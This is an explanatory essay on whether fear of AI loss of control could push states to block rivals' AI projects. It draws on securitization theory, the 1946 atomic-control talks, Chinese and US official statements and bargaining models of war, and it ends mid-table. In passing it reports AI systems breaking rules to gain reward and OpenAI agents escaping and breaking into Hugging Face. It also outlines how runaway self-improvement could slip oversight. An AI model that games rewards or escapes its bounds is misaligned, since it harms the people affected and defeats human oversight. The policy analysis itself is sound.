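# Whether AI dangers become a national security concern that pushes states to block rivals' development

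## The argument and the terms it uses

Governments have often tried to stop other countries from acquiring technologies they consider dangerous, most persistently nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence may become another such technology. It could one day reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers fear that its builders would then face a loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The damage might spread beyond the builder's country, so other governments would have a reason to care about the project before it succeeded. Several writers on security expect those governments to act, with measures ranging from withholding computer chips to bombing data centers.

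It is uncertain how soon this could become a practical matter. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that estimated timelines have shortened quickly since.

### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument is a chain:

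1. A state, or a company on its territory, may build AI that it cannot control.
2. The harm would reach other states.
3. The governments of those states recognize this as a national security threat.
4. They judge stopping the builder better than defending themselves, bargaining or racing to build the same thing first.
5. They have the means to stop the builder and accept the cost.

So they try to block the builder.

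Premises 1 and 2 concern the technology, and the rest concern governments. The difference matters because governments act on what they believe about the technology, even when they are wrong. A government might attack a foreign project that it mistakenly thought was uncontrollable, and it would leave a dangerous project alone if it believed the project was safe.

Experts disagree widely about premise 1. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), loss of control requires AI systems that have the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026, the report found early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. Evidence of the harmful tendency has accumulated since. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that knowingly break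 rules in pursuit of reward, citing among other things the investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such behavior is still far from that of a system nobody can stop. At the pessimistic end, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats loss of control as the default outcome of near-term superintelligence and human extinction as the likely result.

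Premise 2 depends on how large the failure is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls short of the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Only strict loss of control necessarily crosses borders. Stix and colleagues grade events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence, but not by how far the harm spreads geographically. A bounded failure might wreck one country's banking system while its neighbors lost little more than some trade.

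Premise 3 holds only if officials come to accept the danger as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. International relations scholars call this process securitization. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) are more confident in officials. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects and that many analysts in the US national security establishment already know what is at stake. But agencies would spy on a rival's best technology anyway, for ordinary military and economic reasons, so their spying is weak evidence that anyone fears an accident.

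Premise 4 is comparative, and it fails if any one of the alternatives looks better than blocking. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favor defense in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to prepare for adversaries' AI-enabled forces, without restricting the pace of AI progress. That would help against a hostile army or a bounded accident, but it is harder to see how it would help against a superintelligence that nobody controls. Bargaining can fail because of a commitment problem, in which a state that grows stronger cannot bind itself to honor the deal later. Rendall and colleagues describe Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for racing, which is that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to make its AI safe.

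The dispute over premise 5 is partly about how physically vulnerable AI development is. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier AI needs data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to block a rival's development. They also note that the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and they find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity" unless that rival were about to gain a decisive advantage.

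A chain of five premises can be weaker than it feels. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney does a similar calculation for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states hold back from a bid for superintelligence because rivals would sabotage it. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect a US superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China would then attack US AI development effectively, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The product is roughly 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgments, and they are useful mainly for showing which steps are most doubtful. A low probability for the whole chain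 does not make blocking equally unlikely, since states may block each other's AI development for reasons unrelated to loss of control.

### Three routes to loss of control

Whether the harm crosses borders depends on how people lose control of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describes three ways this could happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides them similarly: people may cede control passively, AI systems may actively undermine it, or someone may deliberately release highly autonomous agents.

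Gradual dependence is the slowest of the three. Companies and ministries hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, and because competitors are doing so. People lose the skills to take the work back, institutions reorganize around AI, and eventually the change becomes too difficult for anyone to be willing to reverse. This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Most of the harm stays in the country that chose it. The practice may spread through competition, but each country that follows gives up control by its own decisions, and destroying a foreign data center would not restore it. Military dependence is the exception, because a mistaken nuclear launch would hit another country. Rendall and colleagues warn that states might delegate launch decisions to AI, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

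Another route begins when a person or government deliberately releases an agent without safeguards. The harm can cross borders almost at once, because software can copy itself over networks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for continuous monitoring of systems with frontier hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in case they begin to power fully autonomous agents in cyberspace. Someone other than the developer could release the agent, such as a thief or anyone who downloads a model the developer has published. A foreign government worried about this would want the developer to guard its models. Once copies were circulating, stopping the developer's next project would not recall them.

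The last route is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all AI research and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers. Once AI systems can do this work alone, a developer can run a great many of them at machine speed, with minimal human oversight. The process may end in a superintelligence whose goals nobody has checked and whose reach would be global. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give other states time to respond. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that it might take only days or weeks.

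The five-premise argument fits a recursion best, because the potential harm reaches everyone and the project has an owner and, with current technology, occupies very large buildings. But a recursion is also the most plausible way for one country to pull far ahead of the others, which gives rivals a second reason to fear it.

### Fear of accident and fear of dominance

A state may fear that a rival will lose control of its AI and that the harm will spread across borders (fear of accident), or that the rival will keep control of a powerful AI and use it to gain power over other states (fear of dominance).

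A single project can raise both the fear that a rival will become dominant and the fear that no one will control the AI. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed that accompanied the March 2025 paper, describes a scenario in which Beijing has overtaken American laboratories and is close to a superintelligence that improves itself. The op-ed argues that US security would be under existential threat "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control over what it was building". Washington would face a rival with overwhelming power if Chinese engineers kept control, and both countries would face the same uncontrolled system if they lost it. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the same point about any builder, which could undermine its rivals' security if it retains control and everyone's if it loses control.

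The dilemma is a strong reason to expect blocking, because a government need not know which outcome is coming in order to act. For the same reason, the dilemma can't show which fear motivated the government. If the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, for example, the sabotage would be consistent with either fear, so an observer could not count it as proof that governments fear losing control of AI without already assuming that motive.

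Much of the writing on the subject makes this mistake easy to make. Delaney's reasons why China might expect disempowerment, for instance, include both a decisive American advantage and a misaligned American superintelligence (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended). Delaney treats the two as equally bad for China, and the 70 percent figure covers both, so it cannot show how much of the expected reaction comes from either. The term "existential threat" is also ambiguous. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, in national security usage it can mean a country's loss of its powers, without implying human extinction. An official who applies the phrase to foreign AI may be thinking only of dominance.

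Some writers who take loss of control very seriously still do not rely on it to explain why states would attack each other. Barnett and Scher think uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but when they describe countries sabotaging each other's AI projects, the motive they give is the balance of power. In *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, states that are falling behind attack the leader because they foresee total defeat, and escape from human control is a separate ending for a race that nobody interrupts.

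Some evidence can help show whether a government fears an accident or a rival's dominance. Better safety work by the builder should calm a government that fears an accident, but it may alarm one that fears a capable, obedient weapon. How a government treats its allies' projects is also evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that a recursion would give even the builder's allies grounds for grave concern, since a loss of control would threaten them too. If a government obstructs its adversaries' projects but welcomes equally risky ones among its allies, fear of dominance explains its conduct better than fear of an accident.

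### Forms of blocking

Blocking is any effort by one state to stop or slow another's development of a technology. The main forms, in rough order of severity, are these:

- Export controls withhold the inputs, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them.
- Sanctions go beyond the technology itself and cut companies or whole economies off from trade and finance.
- Diplomatic pressure is hard to place, since a private protest is milder than any sanction and an ultimatum may be the last step before force.
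- Sabotage damages the project itself, usually in a way that the attacker can deny. Delaney lists cyberattacks on training runs and hired criminals who cut a data center's cables or grid connection.
- Military attack means open force, such as missile strikes on data centers and power infrastructure. The extreme case on Delaney's list is a set of nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the continental United States.

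The argument's conclusion means little until someone specifies which of these it predicts. A powerful state that imposes export controls loses some sales and goodwill, while one that attacks a nuclear-armed rival could lose its cities, so premise 5 may hold for export controls and fail for attacks. Definitions also differ. Delaney mentions export controls and sanctions only in a note, as a different kind of pressure. He tests the argument by whether attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so even a decade of chip controls would not count.

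RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes between preemptive and preventive attack, a distinction that also applies to force and sabotage against a rival's AI development. Preemption answers an attack that a state believes is imminent. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967. A state takes preventive action when it expects a threat to grow and would rather fight sooner than later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 or the United States led the invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts truly preemptive attack as self-defense, but usually not preventive attack. RAND treats the two as ends of a continuum and argues that striking first becomes more attractive as the threat looks more certain and the advantage of going first grows.

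Writers on AI often say "preemptive" when they mean preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the sabotage of AI projects to US "preemption" of Iran's nuclear program, which is prevention by RAND's definitions. The distinction matters legally, and they argue that AI belongs closer to the preemptive end because a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. Even if they are right, the argument does not apply to accidents. RAND defines both kinds of strike by the belief that an enemy will otherwise attack, and a laboratory about to lose control of its AI is not planning to attack anyone. A government that bombed it would be taking preventive action against a hazard, and would need a legal justification other than self-defense against an aggressor.

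### Forecast, explanation and advice

People use the argument to predict what states will do, to explain what they have done and to recommend what they should do. Each use needs different support. Delaney calls the prediction "descriptive" MAIM and the recommendation "normative" MAIM, and notes that several critics of the March 2025 paper had confused the two.

A forecast needs assumptions about what governments will come to believe and what risks they will take. Even forecasters who assume that states fear a rival's dominance disagree about who would attack whom. In *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, the states that are behind attack the leader. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash worked through three scenarios for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive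 tasks. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a leader attacking to preserve its monopoly on the technology is relatively more likely than rivals attacking to prevent one.

The claim that a government restricted a rival's AI because AI is dangerous requires evidence of motive. There must be some sign that officials acted because of the danger, and that they would have acted differently if they had wanted only to stay ahead. The fact that the government imposed restrictions and that AI is dangerous is not enough to show this.

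Advice can be sound even if no government will follow it, but its soundness depends directly on whether premises 1 and 2 are true, since a strike on a harmless project would be a disaster and achieve nothing. The best-known recommendation of force against uncontrolled AI is advice in this sense, because it urged governments to adopt a policy they did not have. As Abecassis recounts in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, whose signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it.

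## When governments treat a foreign hazard as a security threat

Governments leave most grave dangers to ordinary ministries. Influenza kills more people in most countries than foreign armies do, yet health officials deal with it under normal budgets and laws. The third premise of the argument is that governments would treat a foreign AI accident differently. Securitization theory helps identify what would have to happen before a government blocked a rival's AI project out of fear of an accident.

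### How an issue becomes a security threat

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that people turn an issue into a security threat largely by what they say about it. Someone with standing, such as a president or a general, declares that something of great value, usually the state or the nation, will not survive unless the government acts at once. If an audience accepts the claim, the government gains permission to break rules that normally bind it, for example by spending money in secret, censoring the press or attacking another country.

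Buzan and colleagues use the term "securitizing move" for declaring something a security threat before any audience has accepted the claim. Alarming speeches about AI are common and easy to make, but they show only that somebody has tried to securitize the issue. Better evidence of success is that other people let the government do something they would otherwise have resisted.

Securitization theory is vague about which audience leaders must persuade. For a military attack on a foreign data center, the audience might be a legislature, allied governments or the voters who would suffer the consequences of a war. Juha Vuori (2008), who applied the theory to China, argued that leaders of non-democratic states also have to persuade people, though these may be party officials and the security services. An article in a party journal can therefore be part of securitization even if few ordinary citizens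 read it.

Buzan and colleagues set aside whether a danger is real, since governments securitize imaginary dangers and neglect real ones. The argument that AI dangers push states to block rivals' development also requires the danger to come from abroad, which their theory does not. A government that feared an accident in its own country's laboratories would license or close them, but that fear would give it no reason to interfere with laboratories elsewhere. So for each official statement, it matters whose AI the speaker has in mind and what the speaker expects to go wrong.

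### When humanity is to be protected

An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone, so a speaker might ask people to protect humanity and not only their own nation. Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced the term "macrosecuritization" for threats on this larger scale. The term also covers threats to groups smaller than humanity. In the Cold War, one side sought to protect the free world and the other socialism, and each absorbed many local quarrels into one global struggle. Nuclear war and climate change are the usual examples of physical dangers presented as threats to the whole species.

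If superintelligence endangers humanity no matter who builds it, the natural remedy is for all the builders to stop, whereas if the danger is to the nation from a foreign superintelligence, the natural remedy is to stop the foreign builders. A government that fears an accident could still treat the danger as a national threat by assuming that its own engineers are careful and its rival's are reckless. The five-premise argument depends on something like that assumption, because a government that thought its own project equally dangerous would gain little safety by blocking only its rival's.

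Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, studied why great powers so often fail to treat threats to humanity as such. In his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), he mainly blamed rivalry. Leaders hear the same technology described both as a threat to human survival that states must restrain together and as a threat to the nation if an enemy masters it first. Leaders who distrust each other tend to prefer the second account, and then seek to acquire the technology quickly.

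States have sometimes resisted this tendency. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and the United States and the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons. But substitutes for the chemicals were becoming available, and US officials had already concluded that they could do without biological weapons. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing. Sears's account is most worrying for a technology that leaders expect to be decisive, as many expect AI to be.

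### The plan to control atomic energy in 1946

One of Sears's cases is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution. The Assembly asked the commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals, at a time when only the United States had any.

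The US State Department commissioned a plan from a group of advisers under David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The advisers concluded in March 1946 that inspection alone would fail. The same uranium and plants could serve peaceful power or bombs, so inspectors would have to detect bad intentions in legal activity. The advisers proposed an international authority that would own or run every dangerous stage, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and leave only safer work to nations. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that wanted a bomb would have to seize a plant openly, which would warn the others.

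President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the commission in June. Baruch told the delegates that they faced a choice between "the quick and the dead". He also changed the plan so that violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working.

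Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and the veto would stay. On July 1, while the talks were under way, the United States tested an atomic bomb on a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll. At the end of December the commission approved a report based on the US plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

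The American and Soviet governments both appealed to human survival, but each proposed that the other give up its advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and renounced the bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories. The deadlock was a commitment problem as well as a failure of persuasion, so even leaders who sincerely feared for humanity could have reached it.

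On another reading, the plan never had a chance. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, and the historian David Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin was set on having his own bomb. If so, the diplomacy of 1946 shows more about what leaders do once they have decided than about how they come to see a danger. The case supports Sears's claim that appeals to humanity are weak against rivalry, but it is poorer evidence that better appeals would have worked.

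The bomb is not a close match for AI either. In 1946 people feared what a government would do with a weapon it fully controlled, so even the threat to humanity depended on a rival's choices. An uncontrolled AI would endanger the country that built it, which ought to make restraint more attractive to the builder. *Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy*, by the Shanghai scholars Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), argues that the comparison also hides differences in how the two technologies work and cause harm, and that it encourages people to see AI as a contest between two superpowers and overlook everyone else.

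### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese regulators put loss of control into official guidance two years before the alarm of late 2026. Reuters traces the wording in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which The Straits Times carried in 2026. In September 2024, a safety framework drawn up under the Cyberspace Administration of China included a scenario in which future AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, until it competes with humans for control. In September 2025, the regulators revised the scenario to begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. They also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary later published on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival.

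None of this concerns a particular country's AI. The framework guides AI development in China, so in practice it covers domestic accidents. So do the rules for AI agents that the regulator and other agencies issued in May 2026. They list "operational loss of control" among the risks and require developers to be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behavior.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In *Accelerating the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System*, a later article for the People's Daily, Zhang Hongshi (2026) lists systems slipping out of control among the risks and calls for regular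 consultation between departments, emergency drills and human backup for high-risk systems. Zhang heads a provincial academy of social sciences, so the article shows how Xi's instruction is spreading through official institutions, but it doesn't show that drills have taken place.

Chinese security officials have been more specific about foreign AI, but their concern is what an adversary would do with an AI it controls. In an essay published on September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026)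 reports his warning that hostile use of AI could endanger the country's institutions and ideology.

Chen could have cited a foreign accident, since OpenAI's agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face in July. Press accounts of the essay focus instead on hostile use. Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), offers an explanation: Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart before any rogue agent does.

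The closest thing to a Chinese complaint about a foreign accident came earlier, from a journalist. In a February 2026 interview in the People's Daily (2026), the commentator Peng Fei said that the effects of losing control of a superintelligence would cross borders, and that some developed countries were pressing the accelerator to the floor. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences answered that states with advanced technology had a special duty to prevent blind development from spreading its risks to others. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the exchange in English. The exchange contains every element of premise 3 except the government. Zeng proposed an effective international institution and a somewhat slower pace, and did not suggest that China should stop anyone.

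### The Qiushi article on an "intelligence explosion"

On November 16, 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a stronger warning in *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan added that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

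Readers disagree about what the passage signals. The debate appears in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The meaning of the key term, *zhineng baofa*, is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand it more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

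The looser reading is plausible. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that more and more Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising path to general AI. But most do not picture a rapid loop in which software alone designs better software. Still, Qing Yuan wrote of machines acquiring unexpected goals and threatening human survival, which is alarming whether self-improvement is fast or slow.

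Some of the surrounding record suggests that the passage was deliberate. In July, *Let the Fine Steed of AI Run Both Fast and Steady* (2026), a commentary on Xi's speech on Qiushi's website, listed the dangers as biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data. Four months later the journal was discussing human survival. The website then reprinted the warning on November 27, in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face* (2026), so the editors evidently did not regret it. The idea was not new to officials, though. The commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website had already linked loss of control to human survival, but that outlet is less prominent than Qiushi.

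The article makes only half of a securitizing move. Qing Yuan names a threat to survival and makes humanity the thing to protect, but asks for no exceptional measures. Qing Yuan proposes that cooperation start with uncontroversial topics such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, insists that each country may choose its own model of governance, and blames no country for the danger of runaway AI. Qing Yuan does criticize one country, unnamed but clearly the United States, for treating everything about AI as a security matter and imposing export controls. A government preparing to block foreign AI on safety grounds would be unlikely to want to publish that criticism.

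Official opinion in China could also shift again. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that Beijing has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong its leaders think China is in technology and how well the economy is doing. Officials who warn about AI when they are confident about both may drop those warnings when they become worried.

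### What American officials have said

US officials have rarely discussed loss of control, and when they have, they have mostly described it as a risk in American laboratories. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered models that might evade human control through deception and required companies to report on the most powerful ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced systems for the likelihood of loss of control before companies could deploy them.

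When US officials discuss foreign AI as a threat, their concern is usually that a rival will succeed in developing it. The intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 described a Chinese strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. In November 2024, a congressional commission on economic and security relations with China had recommended a US program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first.

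Congress has come closer to the idea of an accident abroad. In June 2025 the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Representative Jill Tokuda asked the witnesses whether Americans should worry that China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems. She also asked whether a loss of control by any state, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. This is premise 3 almost word for word. But she was only one member, the hearing was about staying ahead, and her question didn't ask the audience to support any action.

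The defense authorization act that became law in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to create a steering committee on the future of AI, which must consider systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence. The committee's work includes assessing how far adversaries have progressed and how the military should govern its own use of such systems. The first task concerns the risk that a rival builds them first, and the second partly concerns the risk of an accident at home. An adversary losing control of its AI fits neither concern exactly, because it would be an accident abroad.

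By September 2026, several lawmakers and the heads of some of the largest technology companies had called for slower AI development because of the danger to humanity, and President Trump had rejected their appeal. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared these fears to "hoaxes" about global warming and Russia. He said that the people calling for a slowdown wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". In terms of the theory, powerful speakers made a securitizing move on behalf of humanity, and the most important member of their audience rejected it.

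Trump's reply fits the pattern Sears described, since he treated a warning about the technology as a threat to a national lead. The Chinese government and state media likewise treated warnings about everyone's safety as moves in the contest between the two countries. Beijing dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's appeal to slow down a "Cold War" tactic, as The Straits Times reported.

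These positions may change. By late November Trump had also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" (quoted by jacquesthibs) and was talking about joint guardrails with China. That would be a step toward recognizing the danger, though it suggests cooperating with China rather than blocking its development.

### Whether officials should call AI a security matter

If securitization depends on what people say, then officials and experts who describe AI as a security threat help make it one. Buzan and colleagues generally preferred to move issues out of the security category, because treating them as emergencies reduces debate and concentrates power.

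Critics also have a worry specific to AI, that the security label may feed a race. Suppose that US officials declare Chinese progress toward superintelligence a threat to national survival. American laboratories then get more money and secrecy, and find it harder to slow down for safety. Chinese officials see the buildup and infer hostile intent. Each government now has better grounds for its fear, and the hurry makes accidents more likely, including the loss of control that prompted the original warning. Qing Yuan makes a related complaint, that treating AI as a security matter has eroded trust and stalled joint work on risk assessment. The complaint is self-interested, since it comes from the target of export controls, but the mechanism is credible.

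The usual reply is that governments will treat foreign AI as a security threat whatever anyone advises. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that no government would leave the development of superintelligence to a private company once officials understood its military value. If he is right, safety advocates who avoid the word "security" will leave the subject to people who care about winning. The record so far partly supports his view. Chen recognized without a safety researcher's help that American hacking models threatened Chinese infrastructure, and US intelligence agencies were tracking Chinese AI long before officials paid much attention to the risk of losing control of AI.

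Even if governments treat AI as a security threat in some form, they could differ on which part of it is the threat. They could see a threat in all of a rival's progress, or only in particular practices, such as releasing dangerous models without safeguards or letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised. Governments have made such distinctions before, even with their enemies. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, whose fallout drifted across borders, but all three kept building bombs.

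## Why fear of a rival's accident differs from fear of a rival's victory

The 1963 test ban was a bargain over a shared hazard. Premise 4 of the argument holds that a government facing a dangerous AI project abroad would rather block it than strike such a bargain, defend itself, or race. Whether this is plausible depends on why bargains fail. Political scientists have studied that question mostly in relation to war, and their answers fit fear of a rival's dominance much better than fear of a rival's accident.

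### Why states fight when a bargain would cost less

War destroys things that both sides want, so it is puzzling that governments choose it deliberately. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made the puzzle precise. In an invented example, two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 from the fighting. War is then worth 50 to the stronger state (60 minus 10) and 30 to the weaker one (40 minus 10). Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as war would. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two governments could not find a deal that both preferred, or could not rely on it, as well as why the attacker expected to gain.

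Sometimes the obstacle is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Japanese leaders had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. Russian leaders believed Japan would not dare to attack and refused to make real concessions. Japan could not change their minds by telling them its army was excellent, because they had no reason to believe it, and revealing the war plan would have ruined it.

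The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides agree about who is stronger. A rising state may promise moderation, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and the other state will have to give in. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect an invasion. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. A Russian promise to stay moderate in the Balkans would have been worthless, since a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

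Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. In the simplest case, where states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers to fight if

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the coming rise in the other state's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 20 percent, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half, no rise is enough, because the rise would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability.

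Applied to AI, the formula suggests that even a decisive shift in power would not make nuclear war between the United States and China rational, since the war would destroy far more than half of what they were fighting over. Sabotage destroys much less, so a modest shift could make it rational. But the formula overstates the case for sabotage, because Powell's model assumes that a fight settles the matter permanently, and an attack on a data center may only delay the project.

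Powell also shows that a prize that can't be divided does not, by itself, make war rational. The rivals could draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't do this because the loser might not honor the result. Being first to superintelligence looks like such a prize, since only one state can be first. States could still agree to share the benefits, or even to let one of them go first, if they could trust the winner afterward.

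### What a builder can and cannot promise

Superintelligence would make the commitment problem unusually severe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. Rivals would have plenty of private information about their progress, because satellites can show how large a data center is but not which algorithms run there. The essay treats commitment as a bigger obstacle than private information. It estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no other country or group of countries could meaningfully constrain it. That country would then keep its earlier treaties only as long as it wished.

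That argument is only about dominance. The essay concedes that other states could accept a foreign superintelligence if its owner could guarantee not to trample them and to share the wealth. But that guarantee would not help if the owner lost control, because the owner's intentions would no longer determine what the superintelligence did.

The remedies differ as well. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let their neighbors take compensating territory. A leading AI power could similarly share its models or chips. This might calm a rival that feared subordination, but it would not reassure one that feared an accident, and it could make an accident more likely by spreading dangerous systems.

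When the danger is an accident, other states can rely on the rival's self-interest as well as its goodwill to try to avoid it. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive advantage requires someone to keep control of the leading AI systems. A higher risk of losing control therefore makes winning the race less valuable.

However, the builder's self-interest offers only partial protection, because the builder may underestimate the danger or disregard the harm to other countries.

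### A worked illustration

A small model can show when these gaps lead to blocking. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. One state, the builder, is deciding whether to build a superintelligence:

- If the builder keeps control, it gains G = 50, and its rival loses W, the cost of living under the builder's dominance.
- If the builder loses control, each side loses L = 100. The probability of this is p.
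- The rival can try to block the project at a cost of C = 20. The attempt works with probability s = 0.5.

The builder goes ahead if its expected gain is larger than its expected loss:

(1 − p)G > pL

With these numbers, it proceeds when p is below one third. The rival tries to block if the harm it expects to prevent is larger than the cost of trying:

s[pL + (1 − p)W] > C

The two states clash when the builder wants to proceed and the rival wants to block. In the table, both states have the same estimate of p.

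| Case | Builder proceeds if p is below | Rival blocks if p is above | They clash when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival fears only an accident (W = 0) | 0.33 | 0.40 | never |
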